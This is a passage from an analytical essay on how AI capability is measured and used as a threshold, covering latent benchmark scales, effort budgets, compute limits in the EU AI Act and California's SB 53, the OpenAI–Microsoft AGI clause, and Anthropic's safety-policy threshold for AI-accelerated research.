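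The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula with data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists old tests such as GSM8K and MMLU alongside recent ones such as FrontierCode. Saturated tests remain useful because they still determine where older models fall on the scale.

Benchmarks differ in how wide a range of models they can separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

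| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to rise from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A gain of 33 percentage points on WeirdML would therefore be much more impressive than the same gain on ARC-AGI, but an ordinary average treats the two gains as equal.

Artificial Analysis launched its own latent scale, the Progress Index, on the same day as version 5. It now publishes both the average and the Progress Index, and its *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to show change over time. This division makes sense because the average can change with buyers' current needs without having to preserve a long series.

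Linking works best between tests written to the same specification, which AI benchmarks rarely are. GSM8K consists of sums that a child could do, while FrontierCode requires changes to large programs. The blogger datamager, who built a similar scale, compares linking to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where scores from 2015 and 2025 are supposed to be comparable despite the new questions. But the College Board, which runs the SAT, redesigned it in 2016 and lowered the maximum score from 2400 to 1600, so it had to publish tables for converting between old and new scores.

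### The curve sets the distances

Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that these distances come from the curve Epoch AI chose. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about equally well. (The two versions explained 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation in scores.)

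The choice between a straight line and a logistic curve can affect whether progress seems to be speeding up. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 96% on a benchmark. The two steps are equal on a straight line, but on the logistic curve the second is 2.2 times as large as the first. Results from other benchmarks limit how far the two versions can diverge, but Ho and colleagues' comparison shows that these results don't establish which curve is right.

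Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad trend, because most plausible curves give similar results. The index scores are also spread so evenly that they correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. But people use the index to judge how large an advance was, and a ranking doesn't measure that.

A bigger disagreement appears when researchers convert the index into other units. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. Steady progress on the index is therefore exponential progress in time horizon for the same models. The test results don't show whether ability has natural units or, if it does, which measure uses them.

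### What rises when the tests change

Using a single number also assumes that models differ mainly in how much general ability they have. Ho and colleagues found that this assumption works well for most benchmarks, but some models have clear specialities. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can recognise places from images. If benchmark designers add many hard coding tests, models that are good at coding will rise on the index, partly because the index will then measure something closer to coding ability.

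Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of improvement roughly doubled that spring, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Around the same time, developers began releasing models trained to reason at length, and designers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These tests separate models more sharply than the older ones, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from tests that happened to suit the new models.

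METR's time horizons also grew faster in 2024, which seems to confirm that the change was real. Lewis replies that METR's tasks have the same flaw. The shortest tasks are single steps and the longer ones require many steps in a row, so a small improvement at each step produces a large improvement on the longer tasks. Both measures may show the speedup because they share this distortion.

Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which supports the suspicion, but a single benchmark could easily miss a real change. Ho and colleagues got similar growth rates when they dropped benchmarks at random, mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. But that check doesn't address Lewis's concern, because random removal leaves the balance between older tests and reasoning tests about the same. A better check would be to drop only the reasoning tests and see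 whether the acceleration remains. If it disappeared, models might still have improved faster at reasoning, but it would be misleading to say that their general ability had improved faster.

Psychologists have met the same difficulty with IQ. The average IQ is 100 by convention, so publishers re-norm each revised test by giving it to a new sample of people and setting that sample's average at 100. In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist, collected studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer test. They usually scored higher on the older one, because it scored them against an earlier generation that had done worse. Flynn calculated that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, a rise now known as the Flynn effect.

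Re-norming had hidden the rise by resetting the average to 100 each time. People who took both tests linked the two scales, as model B links models A and C, and their scores revealed the rise. But linking couldn't establish what the tests measured. People had improved far more at abstract puzzles than at vocabulary or arithmetic. Taken literally, the trend would also mean that the average person in 1900 was close to intellectually disabled by recent norms, which Flynn didn't believe. He concluded that the tests measured something related to intelligence, not intelligence itself.

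Psychologists also had much better data. Lewis points out that a human test may draw on hundreds of items, each tried by thousands of people, whereas the Epoch index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. When education researchers link tests for different school years, the same children can appear to learn faster or slower as they get older, depending on the method.

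### The same ranking with a different price trend

An unreliable distance on the scale matters most when someone uses it in a further calculation. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure how fast AI prices are falling after allowing for improvements in quality. If this year's model costs the same as last year's but is much better, buyers get more for their money, and Zhu had to know how much better the model is to calculate how much more they get.

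Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and built a latent scale from 4,605 benchmark scores. Ten benchmarks served as anchors linking older models to newer ones. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the questions, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

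Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the 496 models in the comparison hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. The price trend changed much more. The table shows the annual fall in the price per token (a token is a short piece of text) at constant capability, from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu calculated it in three ways, which differ in how they handle uncertainty about each model's capability:

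| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 59% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month | 53% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Draw random values from each model's plausible range | 40% | 29% | 0.17 |

Log points are the natural logarithm of the price ratio, so a fall of 0.51 log points is a fall of about 40%.

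Rankings can stay the same after a change like this because they don't record the distances between models. If three models stand at 1, 2 and 3 on one scale and at 1, 2 and 6 on another, the order is identical, but the top model's lead has quadrupled. In Zhu's data, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about the same amount with or without the suspect benchmarks. But the extra amount a buyer seemed to pay for a given step in capability fell by about half in the calculation that ignores uncertainty.

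The evidence for the shift is limited because the only calculation Zhu planned in advance, the one with random values, gave a difference of 0.17, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.32 to 0.67). Zhu argues that this method makes the link between price and capability look weaker than it is, which would also shrink the difference. That is a good reason to take the other two results seriously, but Zhu added one of them after publishing the first version of the paper.

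The lesson about rankings holds whichever calculation is best. Zhu's scale also correlated at 0.93 with the Epoch index. This shows that the two scales rank the models in nearly the same order, but it is weak evidence that either has the right distances between models, though people often take such agreement as a sign that a scale is sound.

Some questions depend only on the order in which an index ranks models. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* measures the gap between open and closed models in months, as how much earlier a closed model reached the same score on the Epoch index. Stretching part of the scale doesn't change this lag, because it keeps the models in the same order. The lag still depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI also warns that developers of open-weight models may optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured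 one.

### A score belongs to a model and a budget

Most leading models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum. That 23-point difference is almost twice Kimi's distance from the leader. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, scores slightly higher at maximum effort than Opus 5.5 does at low effort.

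| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

If capability means what a system can do under stated conditions, Opus 5.5 has a different capability at each effort setting. Quoting only the score of 58 overstates what a customer will get at low effort, and quoting only the score of 35 understates what the model can do for someone willing to pay ten times as much.

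Budgets also affect trends. The Progress Index charts show each model at its highest-scoring setting, whatever that costs. If a developer adds a setting that lets a model reason for twice as long, the line may rise even though the model hasn't improved at any given budget. Comparing prices per token doesn't solve this, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Zhu couldn't determine whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, mainly because the available token counts came from a single round of measurements in summer 2026.

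Another condition is whether the model can use tools. Six of the nine tests in version 5, with 70% of the weight, allow tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter. HLE-Diamond doesn't allow them, and Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the test's reasoning questions but only 58% on its knowledge questions, some of which the model could probably have answered with a web search. The lower score is a fair measure of what the model knows, but it may understate how well the model answers factual questions in ordinary use, where it can often look things up.

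So the model at the top of the index may not be the best one for a particular buyer. Opus 5.5 had the top score when version 5 came out, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it by one point a day later, as Pearl reports. But someone who can spend only about $1.30 per task would almost certainly get better results on these tests from GPT-6.1 Sol than from Opus 5.5.

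## Laws, contracts and safety policies: thresholds that must be written in advance

A law has to set its threshold in advance, because companies need to know whether it covers them before they act. The legislature therefore has to choose the threshold before it knows which systems will exist, and it can't correct a mistake quickly. A buyer who picks the wrong model from an index, by comparison, can switch the next month. Contracts and safety policies also need thresholds set in advance. If one company will pay another until some event occurs, they have to agree beforehand on how to recognise the event. And a developer's promise to take precautions at a certain level of danger means little if the developer can decide later what that level is.

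The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied Waismann's idea of open texture to law. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes roller skates. Lawmakers can write a precise rule, such as a speed limit, or a broad standard, such as Britain's requirement to drive as well as a competent and careful driver. Drivers know exactly what a speed limit allows, but the limit may be far too high in fog. The standard can account for fog, and for phones that nobody had invented when judges first applied it, but a driver may find out only in court whether she met it.

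GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers regulating AI. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks". The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the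 case.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model below that threshold doesn't count, however capable it is. Frontier model developers whose annual revenue is above $500 million have heavier duties.

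Developers can estimate the number of operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens in its training text, and then by six. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread named after its pseudonymous author, Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token and were trained on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion in all:

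6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

If he is right, these models are at seven times the European threshold but below the Californian one.

Nesov lowered an earlier guess to this level after Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But the duties that apply to each new frontier model wouldn't cover the smaller models, however capable they were.

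The number of training operations is a poor guide to ability because developers keep finding better ways to use them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as depending on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Nesov guesses that recent improvements at Anthropic raised effective compute about threefold. A model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then need only 10²⁶, and a law aimed at the same level of ability would have to cut its threshold to a third. A threshold can also cover a mediocre model, because a badly designed training run can use as many operations as a good one.

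### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

Under SB 53, the officials who review the definitions must consider whether developers can apply them before training, how simple they are, and whether outsiders can check the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. Developers have to reserve and pay for their computers in advance, so they can work out early whether the rules will apply.

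A benchmark score would be a much worse threshold, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The score also depends on the set-up, so a law covering models that score above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have applied to GPT-6 Astra in one harness but not in the other. Developers, who normally train their models to score well, would also have a reason to make them score badly.

Training compute is less useful as a threshold when outsiders have to check it, because the figure is hard to dispute only for someone who can see the developer's records. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, and Nesov's first guess for Opus 4 was about four times his current one.

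The forum thread's original poster worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous training if it needs less computing than people thought. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require, and he estimates that training a model like Fable still takes at least 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

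In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits on pretraining loss, which is closer to ability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers would agree on a series of limits, and each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

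Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but he warned that pretraining loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much better at finding security flaws during that stage without any change in its loss.

### The contract that depended on AGI

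OpenAI and Microsoft tried to base a contract on AI capability. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, so the companies eventually had to determine when AGI had been reached. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

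*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report on a more precise definition from 2023, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is an odd definition of general intelligence, because a system that only placed advertisements could qualify, while one that matched any human scientist might not if competitors offered the same thing cheaply. It makes more sense as a contract term, because it protected the investors until OpenAI could pay them in full. But it still required a judgement, because the systems only had to be able to earn the money, not to have earned it yet.

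Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

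Adding a panel was sensible, because OpenAI stood to save money by declaring AGI early and Microsoft stood to gain from a delay. However, the announcement did not name the panel's members or the definition of AGI they would apply, so outsiders would have had little basis for checking the verdict. The agreement also contained thresholds for compute, which is easier to measure than AGI, that would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself.

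The panel lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and process were unchanged, but in April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison interprets these changes as the end of the AGI clause. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the same interpretation and puts the payments at 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

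A fixed deadline, here the end of 2030, is the clearest kind of threshold because nobody needs experts to tell whether it has passed. But by choosing one, the companies gave up any link between the payments and what the systems can do. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, it will keep paying until it reaches the cap or the deadline.

### When a safety test stops ruling anything out

A date is no use for managing a danger that depends on what AI systems can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead lists capabilities that call for stronger precautions. One of them is the ability to do AI research, which could speed up the development of still more capable AI. Anthropic has reworded this threshold several times:

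- **October 2024:** a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.
- **March 2025:** the two conditions became separate levels, with stricter security for the second.
- **July 2026:** Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. (This is Cotra's paraphrase.)

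Developers usually try to show that a model is below such a line with a rule-out test. A model that can't do a few hours of a researcher's work can't do the whole job, so failing the test is reassuring. Passing proves much less, because a model that completes short tasks may still be unable to do the job. When Anthropic's models came close to saturating its tests of AI research, Anthropic could no longer use the results to show that the models were safe, although the results were not evidence that they were dangerous.

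Anthropic then had to rely more on judgement. Its February 2026 risk report cited a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

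METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had considered only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of the work. The July wording meets this objection, since progress can double in speed while people still do part of the work.

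### Twice as fast, by which measure?

The new wording requires Anthropic to measure how fast its models are improving. The company's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The private version said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. That number is consistent with the public statement, but few readers would have guessed the figure was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early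 warning threshold.

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, published in November. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

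These figures can't show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold, because a factor of two is well inside their range. They also depend on the distances between index scores, which are much less reliable than the ranking of the models.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only the public models, he writes, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

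METR had other evidence, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders must largely take them on trust.

"Twice as fast" can also describe very different amounts of help from AI. Cotra works backwards from a doubling in overall progress:

1. Capability grows through better methods and more computing. If AI speeds up only the methods, their growth has to more than double, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times the old rate. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
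2. Researchers find better methods by combining their own work with computing for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(work × computing).
3. With the same computing, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much.
4. New ideas also get harder to find, so the researchers may by now need to work about ten times as fast to keep up the pace.

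Cotra considers this very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. If the policy had referred to the researchers' own speed, Anthropic would have crossed a twofold threshold well before the overall rate of progress doubled. Quoting the 12 as the rate of AI progress would overstate that rate about sixfold.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

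The policy lets Anthropic act on a forecast, since it applies to progress that the company either observes or expects. This makes sense when precautions take months to prepare and measurements arrive late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and the company itself decides whether the progress it expects is enough for the policy to apply. A firm selling shares might want investors to hear that its progress is accelerating, although it can be liable for misleading them.

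### Who may move the line?

The Commission can change the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act. This doesn't require a new law, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within a few months. The Commission can therefore respond quickly to better training methods. It could also raise the threshold to spare a favoured company or lower it to extend its own authority, and few voters follow the procedure. The Commission proposed a package of changes to the Act in November 2025 but kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

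An earlier version of California's bill gave the state's attorney general a similar power. Legislators replaced it with a yearly report containing recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology must deliver its first report by 1 January 2027, and the legislature can then change the definition or do nothing. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but opponents of a change can always ask for another review. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

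On 7 December 2026, without waiting for the first report, some legislators introduced two bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in *RTFB*. AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10²⁵, the same as in Europe. SB 27 would limit how much computing developers can use for AI research and could limit how fast capabilities advance, with the government deciding how the limits change over time. It would give officials far more discretion than the power that legislators removed from SB 53. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but writes that a year earlier he would have worried too much about poor implementation to endorse something like SB 27.

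An expert panel can consider unanticipated evidence that a formula leaves out, but someone has to choose its members and decide when to consult it. Microsoft and OpenAI's panel would have had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. That arrangement was reasonable when OpenAI had a financial motive to declare AGI, but it would be a bad one for a safety rule because a developer could avoid the rule by not consulting the panel.

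Broad standards need the fewest revisions. As GovAI explains, SB 53 uses them for developers' duties, so companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify their claims. The requirements can become stricter as knowledge improves without a change to the law, but they can also weaken if every company treats the industry's current habits as good practice and officials lack the expertise to object.

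Of these arrangements, the European one seems best suited to compute thresholds, because a badly chosen threshold is less harmful there. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a capable model below it. In California, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside the definition whatever it can do. The European version works only if officials are willing to use their discretion and have enough access to use it well. When they change the threshold, they could publish a list of existing models that change category, with the reasons for the change. Companies could then see whether the new threshold covers models that are more dangerous or only models that used more compute.
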